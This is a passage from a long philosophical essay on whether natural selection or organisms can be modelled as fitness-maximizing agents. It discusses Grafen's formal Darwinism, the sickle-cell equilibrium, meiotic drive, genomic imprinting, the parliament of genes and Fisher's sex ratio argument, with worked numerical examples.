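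Godfrey-Smith prefers a simpler question: what will happen if a certain mutation appears in a population in a certain state? Dennett admits that this question is enough for studying selection, but compares limiting oneself to it to working "with both hands tied behind one's back".

Godfrey-Smith's leaner question is easy to answer for the cooperators and defectors. A mutant defector appears among cooperators, has five offspring where they have three, and spreads. The question of what Mother Nature would choose is harder, because we first have to decide what she wants. If she wants a thriving population, she will keep the cooperators, and the prediction is wrong. If she wants whatever reproduces fastest at the moment, we still have to ask Godfrey-Smith's question to find out what that is.

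She would also have to take both sides in every conflict. A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, and selection on the hosts favours ways of avoiding this. If one designer is responsible for both birds, it is hard to say what she is trying to achieve. It is much clearer to say that the cuckoo wants the food for itself and the host wants to raise its own young. Dennett's favourite question about evolution, "who benefits?", directs attention to the cuckoo and the host, so its usefulness is better evidence for treating organisms as agents than for treating selection as one.

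A milder defence of the Mother Nature metaphor is that it makes a complicated process easier to imagine. The philosopher Birch (2019), in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, defends talk of genes as agents on these grounds. Picturing a gene choosing which variant to be can help people follow how variants replace one another across a population, even though nothing inside a cell resembles such a choice. The Mother Nature metaphor could help beginners in the same way. Veit allows that it may be useful for teaching but thinks it probably does more harm than good, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

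Okasha worries mainly about people who know a little about evolution. He thinks that talk of a designer encourages them to treat the simplest kind of selection, in which the best variant wins and mean fitness rises to a maximum, as typical. Specialists know that the conditions for this almost never hold in nature. The mistake is real, and "Mother Nature chose the best" is a fair statement of it, but Okasha presents its link to the metaphor as his own judgement. It would be useful to know whether students who learn about evolution without the metaphor make the mistake less often.

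### Why organisms can still be agents

None of these objections to treating selection as a designer applies directly to organisms. Selection has no foresight, but it can produce animals that prepare for the future, such as swallows that leave before the insects run out. A swallow has a body, senses its surroundings and can behave differently in different conditions. Birch argues that this flexibility gives us something like a real choice to evaluate when we treat an organism as an agent. Selection is a process and has no such range of behaviours to choose from.

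The example of the defectors counts against treating selection as a designer, but it fits treating organisms as agents. An agent that wanted as many offspring as possible would defect, because it would have five instead of three if its partner cooperated and one instead of none if its partner defected. We can therefore predict which behaviour spreads by asking what such an agent would do. The population does worse because every member behaves like an agent pursuing its own fitness. People reach bad collective results in the same way, for example when each fishing crew takes as much as it can from a shared stock, and we don't conclude from those results that the crews had no goals.

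The case for treating organisms as agents depends on what selection produces. Okasha says that when fitness depends on what others do, selection often leads to a population in which each individual has the best available strategy, given the strategies of the rest. But it can also lead to endless cycles in which individuals are never all doing the best they could. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that biologists cannot use the theory of selection alone to justify assuming that organisms are well adapted, and must support the assumption with evidence about the organisms themselves.

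## Does selection produce organisms that behave as if they were maximizing fitness?

Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes a behavioural ecology textbook that says natural selection should design individuals to maximize their fitness. Ecologists who accept this principle can predict what an animal will do by working out its best option. But Birch reports that most population geneticists doubt whether anyone can justify the principle, because in many of their models selection never brings a population to the best available design.

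A proof would have to start from changes in gene frequencies and show that they lead to organisms that behave as if they were maximizing some stated quantity. An organism behaves this way when it does what a maximizer of that quantity would do, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour.

*The Strategic Reference Gene* (2018) defines an organism as a maximizer if, in its present surroundings, no other feasible phenotype (its observable traits, including its behaviour) would give it a higher inclusive fitness than the one it has. This definition compares options at one time, so inclusive fitness need not rise over the generations, just as mean fitness did not rise as the defectors took over.

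Birch distinguishes two claims about individuals that a proof might establish. One is that a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the best feasible phenotype. The other is that selection reliably moves a population towards such a state, even if something stops the population from reaching it.

### Grafen's formal Darwinism

The evolutionary biologist Alan Grafen has made the most sustained attempt to prove that selection produces organisms that behave as if they were maximizing fitness. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, he describes the aim as a mathematical framework for Darwin's central argument, that mechanical processes of inheritance and reproduction can give rise to the appearance of design. Birch sets out the steps of Grafen's attempted proof.

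The population-genetic side uses an equation by George Price, who also reinterpreted Fisher's theorem. Give every individual a score *p* that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions. One such score is the fraction of an individual's copies of a gene that are of a particular variant. If *w* is an individual's number of offspring and transmission is fair, the average score changes in one generation by

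Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *w̄*

The covariance is positive when individuals with high scores tend to have more offspring. Suppose half the individuals in an asexual population carry a variant (*p* = 1) and have three offspring each, while the other half lack it (*p* = 0) and have one each. The covariance is 0.5 and the mean number of offspring is 2, so the variant's frequency rises by 0.25, from one-half to three-quarters.

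For the optimization side, Grafen borrowed a tool that economists use to model rational choice. It consists of a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity to maximize, and the solution is the phenotype for which that quantity is highest. Suppose the quantity is the average number of surviving young. If clutches of four, five and six eggs lead to averages of 3, 3.5 and 2.8, the solution is five eggs.

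Two further ideas connect the sides. There is "scope for selection" if the average of some possible score would change in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some phenotype in the set, were it present. Grafen proved four links, which are easy to follow with the clutches:

1. If every individual has the best phenotype (all the birds lay five eggs), there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
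2. If all individuals fall equally short of the best (all lay four), there is no scope for selection, but there is potential, because a five-egg type would spread.
3. If individuals differ in how well they do (some lay four and some five), there is scope for selection, and every gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with success.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual has the best phenotype.

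The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that each parental gene has a fair chance of reaching the offspring. They also assume that all individuals face the same problem, so if two birds swapped clutch sizes, they would also swap their expected numbers of young. This assumption fails if one bird has a richer territory. Grafen's first version, from 2002, excluded social interactions and any dependence of fitness on how common a phenotype is. In 2006 he extended the links to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximize, but still excluded such dependence.

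### The sickle-cell case

Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example of selection failing to produce the best phenotype throughout a population. People with two copies of the sickle allele have severe anaemia. People with one copy, called heterozygotes, do not have the disease and are more resistant to malaria than people with none. Suppose that in a malarial region fitness is 0.9 for people with no sickle allele, 1 for those with one and 0.2 for those with two.

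If the sickle allele has frequency *q* and people mate at random, a copy of the normal allele shares a body with another normal copy with probability 1 − *q* and with a sickle copy with probability *q*. The average fitness of its bearers is

0.9(1 − *q*) + *q* = 0.9 + 0.1*q*

and by the same reasoning the average for a sickle copy is

(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 1 − 0.8*q*

These are equal when *q* = 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent. Selection brings the population to this point and holds it there. About 79 per cent of births then have no sickle allele, 20 per cent have one and 1.2 per cent have two.

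An agent that wanted as much fitness as possible would be a heterozygote. That phenotype is feasible, since a fifth of the population has it, but four-fifths of each generation lack it because heterozygotes do not breed true. When two heterozygotes have children, on average only half of the children are heterozygotes, and a quarter have the disease.

The agent model still fails if we treat the mixture of genotypes as a strategy, like a poker player's occasional bluffing. A good player mixes only between options that do equally well, and the three genotypes have very different fitnesses. The model also fails if we treat the parents as the agents, because parents who could choose would always join a normal egg to a sickle sperm, or the reverse.

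The condition that fails for organisms holds for alleles. At the equilibrium, normal and sickle copies both have an average fitness of 0.911, so neither would gain by being the other. If the sickle allele fell to 5 per cent, its copies would average 0.96 against 0.905 for normal ones, and its frequency would rise again. As in David Queller's calculation about full and half siblings, it works to start from the allele rather than the animal. Asking what an allele "trying" to outnumber its rival would do gives the right frequencies, but no such question about the whole person does. The condition fails for organisms here because sexual reproduction breaks up the best combination of alleles, not because a gene is harming the rest of the body for its own benefit.

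### What the links leave out

All of Grafen's links remain true in the sickle-cell population. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, think this is why the links fail as a defence of behavioural ecology. An ecologist who expects well-designed animals assumes that development allows a wide enough range of phenotypes for selection to work on, and that the genetics will not keep the best one from taking over the population. Grafen's links would hold even if both assumptions were false everywhere, so they give no reason to accept either.

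The links still hold because of how Grafen defines scope for selection. The sickle-cell population has stopped changing, but it still has scope for selection in his sense because its members differ in fitness and one can always invent a score that rises with fitness, even if no gene corresponds to that score. In Grafen's proof, "no scope for selection" therefore requires more than unchanging gene frequencies.

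Birch also gives a converse example. In a population made up entirely of heterozygotes, everyone has the best phenotype, so by the first link there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But with the fitnesses above, mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.775 in the next generation, and selection begins to remove the sickle allele, which starts at 50 per cent. The absence of scope and potential is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium, and Birch concludes that Grafen's results do not establish that stable populations consist of maximizers. He thinks they do not establish the claim about direction either, because they show which genes are spreading now, and genes can keep replacing one another without their bearers getting any closer to the best phenotype.

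Grafen had drawn attention to these cases himself. He called them exceptional and held that there is a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he can tell that they are exceptional, given that genes often interact. They admit that the success of research that assumes maximization might show this, but then that success would justify the assumption and the links would add nothing. Grafen also suggested that ecologists might need only the cases in which a link holds "substantively", meaning that its "if" clause is true. This does not pick out the right cases, because the "if" clauses of the first three links cover every possibility and exclude one another, so exactly one of the three links holds substantively in every population, well adapted or not.

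In his reply to commentators, Grafen rejected all claims of substantive technical error. This does not fully answer Okasha and Paternotte, whose main complaint was about what the theorems are good for. He welcomed their suggestion to read the links as axioms for the concept of fitness. Biologists have argued for decades about how to define fitness, and the links could serve as conditions that any acceptable definition must meet. The third link determines fitness almost completely, because any two quantities that satisfy it can differ only by an additive constant.

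On this reading, Grafen's results identify the goal a fitness-maximizing organism would need to have, but leave open whether organisms achieve it. Andy Gardner considers that enough, and argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019) that biologists need an agent and a goal to say where a trait's optimum lies. They can then test predictions about how traits vary without believing that any trait is at its optimum. The sickle-cell example partly supports him. If malaria gets worse and the fitness of people without the allele drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the allele's equilibrium frequency rises to 20 per cent, and heterozygotes go from 20 to 32 per cent of births. Someone who reasoned that organisms "want" resistance more when malaria is worse would have correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not that births with the disease would more than triple, to 4 per cent.

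### The streetcar

The biologist Peter Hammerstein proposed a different way to defend the idea that selection produces organisms that behave as if they were maximizing fitness. According to Birch, he compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic details determine the temporary stops. At the final stop, each organism is doing the best it can, given what the others do.

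A new mutation could end the sickle-cell equilibrium. Suppose one produced an allele that protected against malaria in one copy or two without causing anaemia, so that everyone who carried it had a fitness of 1. Mean fitness at the old equilibrium is 0.911, so the new allele would increase by about 10 per cent per generation while it was rare, and would eventually replace both others.

The streetcar gets that far only if such mutations arise while malaria is still present. Birch points out that Grafen cannot use this argument, because Grafen's proofs assume there are no mutations. Birch also thinks it may be a mistake to look for a principle of maximization that theory alone can justify. He would rather find out which conditions allow selection to produce the best phenotype, and then check whether they held in the history of a particular trait. If the trait is close to its optimum, that is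 some evidence that they did.

### When others' behaviour matters

Grafen's remaining restriction, that fitness must not depend on how common a phenotype is, excludes much animal behaviour. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar considers it implausible that selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness when this restriction is not met. The usual response is to settle for a Nash equilibrium, in which each individual does the best it can given what the others are doing.

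In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) looked for a goal that evolved organisms would behave as if they were maximizing. Their model has infinitely many patches, each with room for *N* adults. The adults interact and reproduce asexually, and some of the young move to other patches. A type is "uninvadable" if every mutant type that appears in a population of that type eventually dies out.

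What an uninvadable type maximizes is its "lineage fitness". Start with one mutant of type τ in a population of type θ, and follow its descendants in its own patch until none are left. Lineage fitness is the average number of surviving offspring, counting those that settle elsewhere and the parent itself if it lives on, over all members of this local lineage:

*W*(τ, θ) = Σ *p*ₖ(τ, θ) *w*ₖ(τ, θ)

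Here *w*ₖ is the expected number for a member that lives in a patch with *k* members of the lineage, itself included; *p*ₖ is the probability that a randomly chosen member lives in such a patch; and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N*. The type θ is uninvadable if and only if no mutant has a higher lineage fitness than θ.

This result is exact, but it describes a goal for a gene. Lineage fitness averages over many generations, while an animal has to act within one. Lehmann and colleagues therefore tried two goals that an individual could have. The first was textbook inclusive fitness. The second was the individual's own fitness, averaged over how many of its neighbours might act as it does, with probabilities set by relatedness.

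Neither goal works in general. Small changes in behaviour stop making a difference to both goals at the same points as they do for lineage fitness, but such a point can be a minimum as well as a maximum. In an example with two animals per patch, where each animal's fecundity depends on the behaviour of both, Lehmann and colleagues found a strategy that no mutant could invade at any rate of migration. When few young migrated, however, an agent with the textbook goal would have abandoned that strategy. With other parameter values, the agent would have kept to a strategy that mutants could invade.

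Selection can favour a behaviour that an agent choosing its best reply would reject, because relatives who share a mutation change together, while the agent changes alone. Suppose a new way of hunting works only if both neighbours use it. An animal that switched on its own would be worse off. But if the neighbours are related, both will often carry a gene for the new method, so the gene can spread.

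The textbook goal gives the right answer if the animals' strategies neither strengthen nor weaken one another's effects on fitness, and do not alter how related neighbours are. A pure decision problem, in which only the animal's own action affects its fitness, satisfies both conditions. Lehmann and colleagues also obtained a broader result for weak selection, in which individuals behave as if they were maximizing a weighted sum of payoffs, such as food, rather than of fitness. This sum combines the individual's own payoff, the payoff the group would get if everyone acted the same way, and how far the individual is ahead of its neighbours. The result is probably the best theoretical support for applying the agent model to social behaviour. It does not solve the sickle-cell problem, because each individual in the model has a single parent and inherits its type unchanged, so there are no heterozygotes.

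### Must a fitness maximizer choose consistently?

If organisms behave like maximizers, one might expect them to meet the economists' definition of rationality. Veit notes that economic tools often predict the behaviour of other animals better than that of the humans they were designed for. But Wilson reports that Okasha examines six kinds of case in which adaptive and rational behaviour seem to differ, including circular preferences and risky choices, and offers responses to all of them.

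Rational choice requires that adding an option nobody takes should not change the choice between the others. Suppose a bird can dig out a grub worth 20 units of food in four minutes, or take a caterpillar worth 8 units in one minute. In a poor wood, where it would otherwise find 2 units a minute, the grub yields 20 − 8 = 12 units more than the bird could have found in that time, and the caterpillar 8 − 2 = 6 more, so the bird should dig. In a rich wood, where it would otherwise find 6 units a minute, the grub yields 20 − 24 = −4 and the caterpillar 8 − 6 = 2, so it should take the caterpillar.

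Now suppose that aphids, which are hardly worth eating, live only in rich woods. The bird will choose the grub when it sees a grub and a caterpillar, but the caterpillar when it also sees aphids. It is getting as much food as it can, even though its choices look irrational. If different pairs of foods are typical of different woods, the bird could even choose one food over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

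An economist can restore consistency by describing the options more fully, so that "a grub in a poor wood" and "a grub in a rich wood" count as different options. This is reasonable here because we can measure how much food each wood contains. If biologists redescribed the options whenever an animal surprised them, without such a measurement, no behaviour could count against the claim that the animal was maximizing.

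Risk raises a harder problem. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a seed that stays dormant just survives. A type whose seeds all germinate has the highest average, two seeds per year, but it dies out in the first dry year. If a fraction *g* germinate, the type multiplies by 1 + 3*g* in a wet year and by 1 − *g* in a dry one. Its long-run growth per year is

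√[(1 + 3*g*)(1 − *g*)]

which is greatest when *g* = 1/3, at about 1.15. Selection therefore favours plants whose seeds germinate with a probability of one-third, as if each seed had rolled a die. But on the standard theory of choice under risk, a gamble between two options can't be better than both of them.

The paradox disappears if we measure each seed's success relative to the rest of the population, as Grafen did in his links. When a third of all seeds germinate, the population doubles in a wet year and shrinks to two-thirds in a dry one. A germinating seed's relative success is then 4/2 = 2 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, while a dormant seed's is 1/2 in a wet year and 1/(2/3) = 1.5 in a dry one. Both average 1, so a seed maximizing relative success would be indifferent between them and could follow the die either way. If half the seeds germinated instead, the averages would be 0.8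 for germinating and 1.2 for staying dormant. The seed can therefore be a consistent maximizer of relative success, but the value of each option depends on what the other seeds do.

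## When do an organism's traits serve a single goal?

Grafen's proofs assume that each of a parent's genes has a fair chance of reaching the offspring. Where this holds, the genes in a body mostly spread in the same way, because a gene leaves more copies when the animal carrying it leaves more young. But some genes reach more than their share of the offspring, and they can spread even if the animal has fewer young as a result. Such genes are one of the main threats to unity of purpose, Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent.

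Okasha starts with people, whose actions we can explain by their reasons only if their goals mostly fit together and their actions mostly further those goals. Everyone has lapses, but if someone had too many, we could no longer say what they believed or were trying to achieve. In an organism, the counterpart of coherent goals is a set of traits that all serve its fitness. They will do so only if the genes affecting them have the same evolutionary interests, meaning that whatever helps one gene leave more copies also helps the rest. The organism's behaviour must also depend on its own genes rather than a parasite's.

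### A fly, an ant and a mouse

Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* father only daughters. Males have one X and one Y chromosome, and a sperm produces a daughter if it carries the X or a son if it carries the Y. In males that father only daughters, a variant of the X chromosome known as SR (for "sex ratio") ruins the Y-bearing sperm as they develop.

An ordinary X reaches half of a male's offspring, while SR reaches all of them. If SR did no harm in females, it would spread as long as males carrying it had more than half the usual number of offspring. Genes on chromosomes other than the X and Y reach half of such a male's offspring whatever their sex, so they lose if he fathers fewer, and his Y reaches none. Most of the fly's traits, such as its mating behaviour, help it have more young. But a biologist who assumed that its sperm production served the same goal couldn't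 explain why the fly destroys half its sperm.

Okasha's example of a parasite controlling its host is the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, which infects ants. An infected ant still forages, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha says it is as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals. It may be simpler to say there are two agents, since the fluke has its own body and ancestors, and the climb makes sense as something the fluke does through the ant. The fly is harder to divide into two agents, because it can't live without its X chromosome.

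His last example is imaginary. A gene in a mother mouse causes her to kill any pup that has not inherited it. Suppose she has one copy, her mate has none, and four of their eight pups inherit it. Each pup has a one-half chance of surviving if all eight share her milk, and a three-quarters chance if only four do. If she spares them all, four survive on average, two of them with the gene. If she kills the four that lack it, three survive on average, all with the gene. The killing therefore benefits the gene but reduces the mother's number of surviving young. It also reduces theSPREAD of her other genes. A single copy of a gene elsewhere in her genome reaches half of her pups on average, so the killing lowers its expected number of surviving copies from 2 to 1.5, and selection would favour variants there that prevented it. We can say that a rat kills malformed pups because she wants to save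 her resources for healthy ones, but we can't explain this mouse's behaviour by what she wants, because it leaves her with fewer young.

Red fire ants do something similar. Wilson writes that workers with one version of a gene called *Gp-9* decapitate queens that lack that version, probably recognizing them by smell. He asks why biologists should attribute this goal to the gene when the workers detect and kill the queens. One answer is that most of a worker's other genes are probably no more likely to be in the queens she spares than in the ones she kills. If so, an ant pursuing her own inclusive fitness would have no reason to choose her victims this way.

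### How much harm can a driving gene do?

Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or is harmed (Ågren and Clark, 2018). In meiotic drive, such a gene gets into more than its share of the working sperm or eggs.

Suppose that a new gene, on a chromosome other than the X or Y, gets into 95 per cent of a male carrier's sperm but only the usual 50 per cent of a female carrier's eggs. While the gene is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy, and half the carriers are male. In a population of constant size, an average animal has two offspring. If carriers of either sex have *w* times as many, a male passes the gene to 0.95 × 2*w* offspring and a female to 0.5 × 2*w*. Each copy therefore leaves on average

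½(0.95 × 2*w* + 0.5 × 2*w*) = (0.95 + 0.5)*w* = 1.45*w*

copies in the next generation. The gene spreads if this is more than 1, which means that

*w* > 1/(0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.69

A gene with fair transmission in both sexes can spread only if its carriers have more offspring than non-carriers (*w* > 1). The driving gene can spread even if its carriers have 30 per cent fewer. If they have 20 per cent fewer, it still becomes 16 per cent more common each generation, or ten times as common in about sixteen generations.

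Drive stops helping the gene spread once most animals have two copies, because a copy that displaces an identical one doesn't make the gene more common. If two copies do no more harm than one, the gene will still replace the other version completely, and every animal will have 20 per cent fewer offspring than its ancestors would have had in the same conditions. If two copies do much more harm, the gene may stop spreading before that happens.

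This may be part of what has happened to SR. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell 2019) reports that SR's frequency reaches about 30 per cent near the US-Mexico border and falls to zero in Canada, and that the pattern in the United States has hardly changed in 80 years. Females with two copies of SR have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. SR males also do badly when a female mates with several males, because they transfer fewer sperm. Females in the north, where SR is rare, mate with more males than females in the south do. Price and colleagues think these two disadvantages together could keep the pattern stable.

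### Copies from the mother and copies from the father

Genes can have different interests even when all of them have a fair chance of reaching the offspring. A few mammalian genes undergo genomic imprinting, in which chemical marks made in the egg or sperm leave only one parent's copy active. In mice, the father's copy of *Igf2* is active and makes a fetal growth factor. The mother's copy of *Igf2r* is active and makes a receptor that captures this growth factor and takes it into the cell to be broken down. Mice that inherit a defective *Igf2* from their father are born small, but those that inherit it from their mother are of normal size. Mice that inherit a defective *Igf2r* from their mother grow too large.

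The evolutionary biologist David Haig explains this by kinship. A fetus that takes more food from its mother leaves less for her other young, who may have different fathers. A copy of a gene that came from the mother has a one-half chance of being in each of them. A copy that came from the father has almost none. Suppose that extra food raises the expected number of offspring of the fetus by 0.1 and lowers that of a half sibling by 0.3. The effect on inclusive fitness depends on which copy we ask about:

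- For the mother's copy, it is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05.
- For the father's copy, it is 0.1 − 0 × 0.3 = 0.1.
- For a gene without a mark, which could have come from either parent, it is 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.025.

Selection therefore favours activity that increases growth when a gene copy comes from the father, and activity that restrains growth when it comes from the mother, as with *Igf2* and its receptor.

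Gardner and Ubeda (2017) treat genomic imprinting as a standard case of intragenomic conflict, which they define as different genes in the same genome having different agendas. The conflict matters when a change to the organism would raise one gene's inclusive fitness and lower another's. By "gene" they mean a particular piece of DNA in a particular body, since only a physical copy comes from one parent or the other. Okasha's earlier definition required a gene to gain a transmission advantage over others in the same organism, and Gardner and Ubeda object that this leaves out imprinting. Their definition does not cover conflict between a mother and her offspring, because those genes are in different bodies.

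Intragenomic conflict need not harm the organism. The average of −0.05 and 0.1 is 0.025, which is the figure for both an unmarked gene and the fetus as a whole. If the two copies had equal influence, the fetus could end up taking as much food as an agent maximizing its own inclusive fitness would. Okasha's requirement that the genes have identical interests therefore seems too strict, because differing interests are enough if they balance.

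But often they don't balance. Suppose that ten units of growth factor would be best for the father's copy and six for the mother's. If the father's copy makes ten, that is already too much for the mother's copy, so its best response is to make none. The fetus gets ten units, although its own optimum is between six and ten. Gardner and Ubeda call this the "loudest-voice prevails" principle. Genes with opposite effects can also escalate, with one making more growth factor and another making more of the receptor that removes it. This wastes resources and makes mutations more dangerous, because a fault on one side leaves the other unopposed. Gardner and Ubeda give Prader–Willi syndrome, a human disorder involving imprinted genes, as an example of a harmful mutation where genes are in conflict.

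### Fair meiosis and one-parent inheritance

Organisms seem to function as coherent, purposeful wholes, although selfish genes and cancer cells could undermine them from within. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) call this the "paradox of the organism" in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*. Okasha thinks organisms remain coherent because they have evolved ways of suppressing such conflict.

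One of these is fair meiosis. Most cells in an animal's body have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Meiosis is the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, each with a single set. It is fair when both of a parent's copies of a gene have an equal chance of ending up in each sperm or egg, as they normally do. A gene then cannot gain at the expense of its counterpart in the other set, and can leave more copies only by helping its carriers or their relatives to reproduce.

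Meiosis also shuffles genes by exchanging stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes. This makes drive harder to evolve, because a driver usually needs at least two parts: one that attacks chromosomes carrying a certain target, and a version of the target that resists the attack. If shuffling separates them, the attacking part can end up on a chromosome that it destroys. The parts of SR stay together because long stretches of the chromosome are inverted, which prevents exchange with an ordinary X. Price and colleagues put the number of genes locked together this way at more than 2,100.

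Organisms limit another kind of conflict by inheriting organelles from only one parent. Mitochondria, the organelles that supply a cell with usable energy, have a little DNA of their own. If an embryo received mitochondria from both parents, a type that multiplied quickly could crowd out the other even if it supplied energy less well. In most animals, mitochondria come only from the mother, so those in one body are usually almost identical and competition among them makes little difference.

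But inheritance from the mother creates another conflict, because sons don't pass on mitochondrial genes. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making working pollen. This doesn't reduce their own transmission, since pollen doesn't transmit them, and it increases their transmission if the plant uses the saved resources to make more seeds. But it removes one of the ways that genes in the cell nucleus can reach the next generation, because they are transmitted through pollen as well as seeds.

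### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh thought that even a gene that evaded these safeguards would usually be disabled eventually. If the gene reduces the fitness of most other genes in the body, a mutation that disables it can arise in any of those genes and may spread. He compared the genome to a parliament in which a small "cabal" faces a large "commonwealth" of genes with a common interest in stopping it.

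Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this idea with mathematical models and simulations. They considered genes that gain by distorting a trait, such as the sex ratio of a brood. In their basic model, a carrier with one copy passes the distorter to a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring and loses a fraction *c* of its fitness. The distorter spreads if (1 + *t*)(1 − *c*) is more than 1. Setting *t* to 0.45 gives the condition we found for the gene that reaches 95 per cent of sperm and 50 per cent of eggs.

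Once the distorter is common, a gene that suppresses it will spread if suppression reduces the organism's fitness less than the distortion does. If the distorter reduces fitness by 20 per cent and suppressing it reduces fitness by 5 per cent, carriers of the suppressor have a fitness of 0.95 against 0.8 for the rest, so the suppressor increases by about 19 per cent per generation while it is rare. In the version where the suppressor acts only when a distorter is present, the distorter then disappears, because suppression lowers its carriers' fitness and the distorter no longer gains from drive.

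A weak distorter might escape suppression if it did less harm than suppression would, but Scott and West argue that selection will make it stronger. In one of their examples, a distorter of strength *k* has a transmission advantage of *t* = *k* and reduces the organism's fitness by *k*/2, while suppression reduces it by 0.1, so no suppressor can spread when *k* is below 0.2. But stronger distorters leave more copies in offspring than weaker ones until *k* reaches its maximum of 1, so selection pushes *k* past 0.2 and a suppressor can then spread.

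Suppressors take time to arise, and the trait remains distorted until they do. If the cabal makes up a fraction θ of the genome, and distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion over the long run is about

*k*θ/(1 − θ)

Scott and West estimate that θ is about 0.04 for the human genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters, which are those on a woman's X chromosomes and in her mitochondria. The average distortion would then be only about 4 per cent of *k*. Genome size makes no difference, since a larger genome produces more of both distorters and suppressors. But the average does depend on how easily suppressors arise, and would be about 42 per cent of *k* if they arose a tenth as often per gene as distorters.

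The evidence from flies mostly fits the model. In *Drosophila simulans*, populations with stronger sex-ratio distorters also have stronger suppression. Suppressors also evolved in laboratory populations of two species with X-linked drivers. Crosses between species can produce broods with unusual sex ratios, apparently because the hybrids inherit a distorter without the suppressor that had hidden its effect. Price and colleagues describe a case observed in the wild, in which a driver called *Paris* spread through African populations of *D. simulans* over about two decades, followed within years by suppressors on the Y and other chromosomes.

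Okasha's fly, however, does not fit the parliament of genes hypothesis. The SR chromosome is more than a million years old, and nobody has found a suppressor, although researchers have searched since the 1940s. The species is abundant, and one of its subspecies did evolve complete suppression of a different, younger driver. Price and colleagues suggest that SR may have overcome a series of suppressors and become so complicated that a new one is very unlikely. This is speculation, but if it is right, suppressors of SR arise far less often than the hypothesis requires.

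Scott and West claim only that strong distortion will be unusual, so one exception does not refute them. But it is hard to tell how unusual strong distortion is. As Price and colleagues point out, researchers know most about drivers in flies and mice, and most easily notice those that produce single-sex broods. They are most likely to miss weak distorters, which the model predicts will sometimes survive.

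### How much conflict can the agent model tolerate?

Wilson quotes Okasha as saying that we cannot regard an organism as agent-like where unity of purpose "does not obtain". Taken strictly, this might rule out almost every organism, since imprinting and drive are widespread. But Okasha allows for some disunity. Wilson replies that it is then unclear when biologists should switch from treating the organism as an agent to treating its genes as agents. For example, they might still say that a plant without pollen "tolerates" its mitochondrial genes, as a person might put up with a bad habit.

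Scott and West's model suggests that an organism "tolerates" a distortion only if preventing it would reduce the organism's fitness more than the distortion does. This could be true of some plants. But if a plant would gain fitness overall by suppressing the distortion, and lacks a suppressor only because the right mutation has not occurred, then it is wrong to explain the sterility as something the plant has decided to put up with.

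It also helps to ask about one trait at a time. Gardner and Ubeda compare genes on a male's X chromosome, which he got from his mother and passes only to his daughters, with genes on his ordinary chromosomes. They work out how large the cost of a trait can be, as a fraction of its benefit, before selection on each gene opposes it:

| Trait | Limit for an X-linked gene | Limit for a gene on an ordinary chromosome |
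|---|---|---|
| **Helping his mother's other young, who have different fathers** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Caring for his daughters** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **An ornament that attracts predators in both sexes but helps only males to mate** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The limits differ in the first row because of where the genes came from, in the second because of where they will be passed on, and in the third because X-linked genes spend two-thirds of their time in females, where the ornament is useless. Selection on the two genes conflicts only when the loss from the trait falls between the two limits. If a male loses a tenth of what his mother's other young gain from his help, selection on both genes favours helping, and if he loses three-quarters, selection on neither does. Being caught by a hawk reduces the chance of being passed on for nearly all of an animal's genes, so biologists can ignore these differences when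 they study how it escapes.

According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Paradox of the Organism*, a 2025 collection edited by Ågren and Patten, one contributing biologist regards "conflict" between levels of an organism as a metaphor and thinks we should view selfish parts, such as cancers, as separate from the organism. This approach works well for the fluke in the ant but less well for SR, which also carries many genes that the fly needs to live.

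Even if we have to check for conflict trait by trait, we don't have to check every trait equally carefully. The agent model may therefore keep some advantage over talk of functions, which already goes trait by trait. Gardner and Ubeda expect little conflict among the ordinary, unimprinted genes that make up most of the genome, and more where genes on the X chromosome are involved. Sex ratios are an obvious place to look for conflict, since X-linked, Y-linked and mitochondrial genes can all gain by distorting them. Yet Scott and West note that sex ratios have provided some of the clearest evidence that individuals behave as if they were maximizing fitness.

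## Did strategic reasoning predict the sex ratios found in nature?

A parent that wanted as many grandchildren as possible would have to decide how many of its young should be sons. The best number depends on how many sons other parents are having, and biologists can test the answer by counting the males and females among young animals.

### Why the rarer sex is the better investment

Fisher gave the basic answer in 1930. Suppose a generation has 20 males and 80 females, and each female has five young. All 400 young have a father, so the males average 20 each. A mother with two sons and eight daughters, the same mix as the population, can expect

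2 × 20 + 8 × 5 = 80

grandchildren. A mother with ten sons can expect 200. If her young inherit the tendency to have sons, it will spread, but males then become more common and the advantage shrinks. When there are equal numbers of each sex, males and females both average five young, and a mother of ten can expect 50 grandchildren whatever mix she has. If males became the more common sex, mothers with extra daughters would do better.

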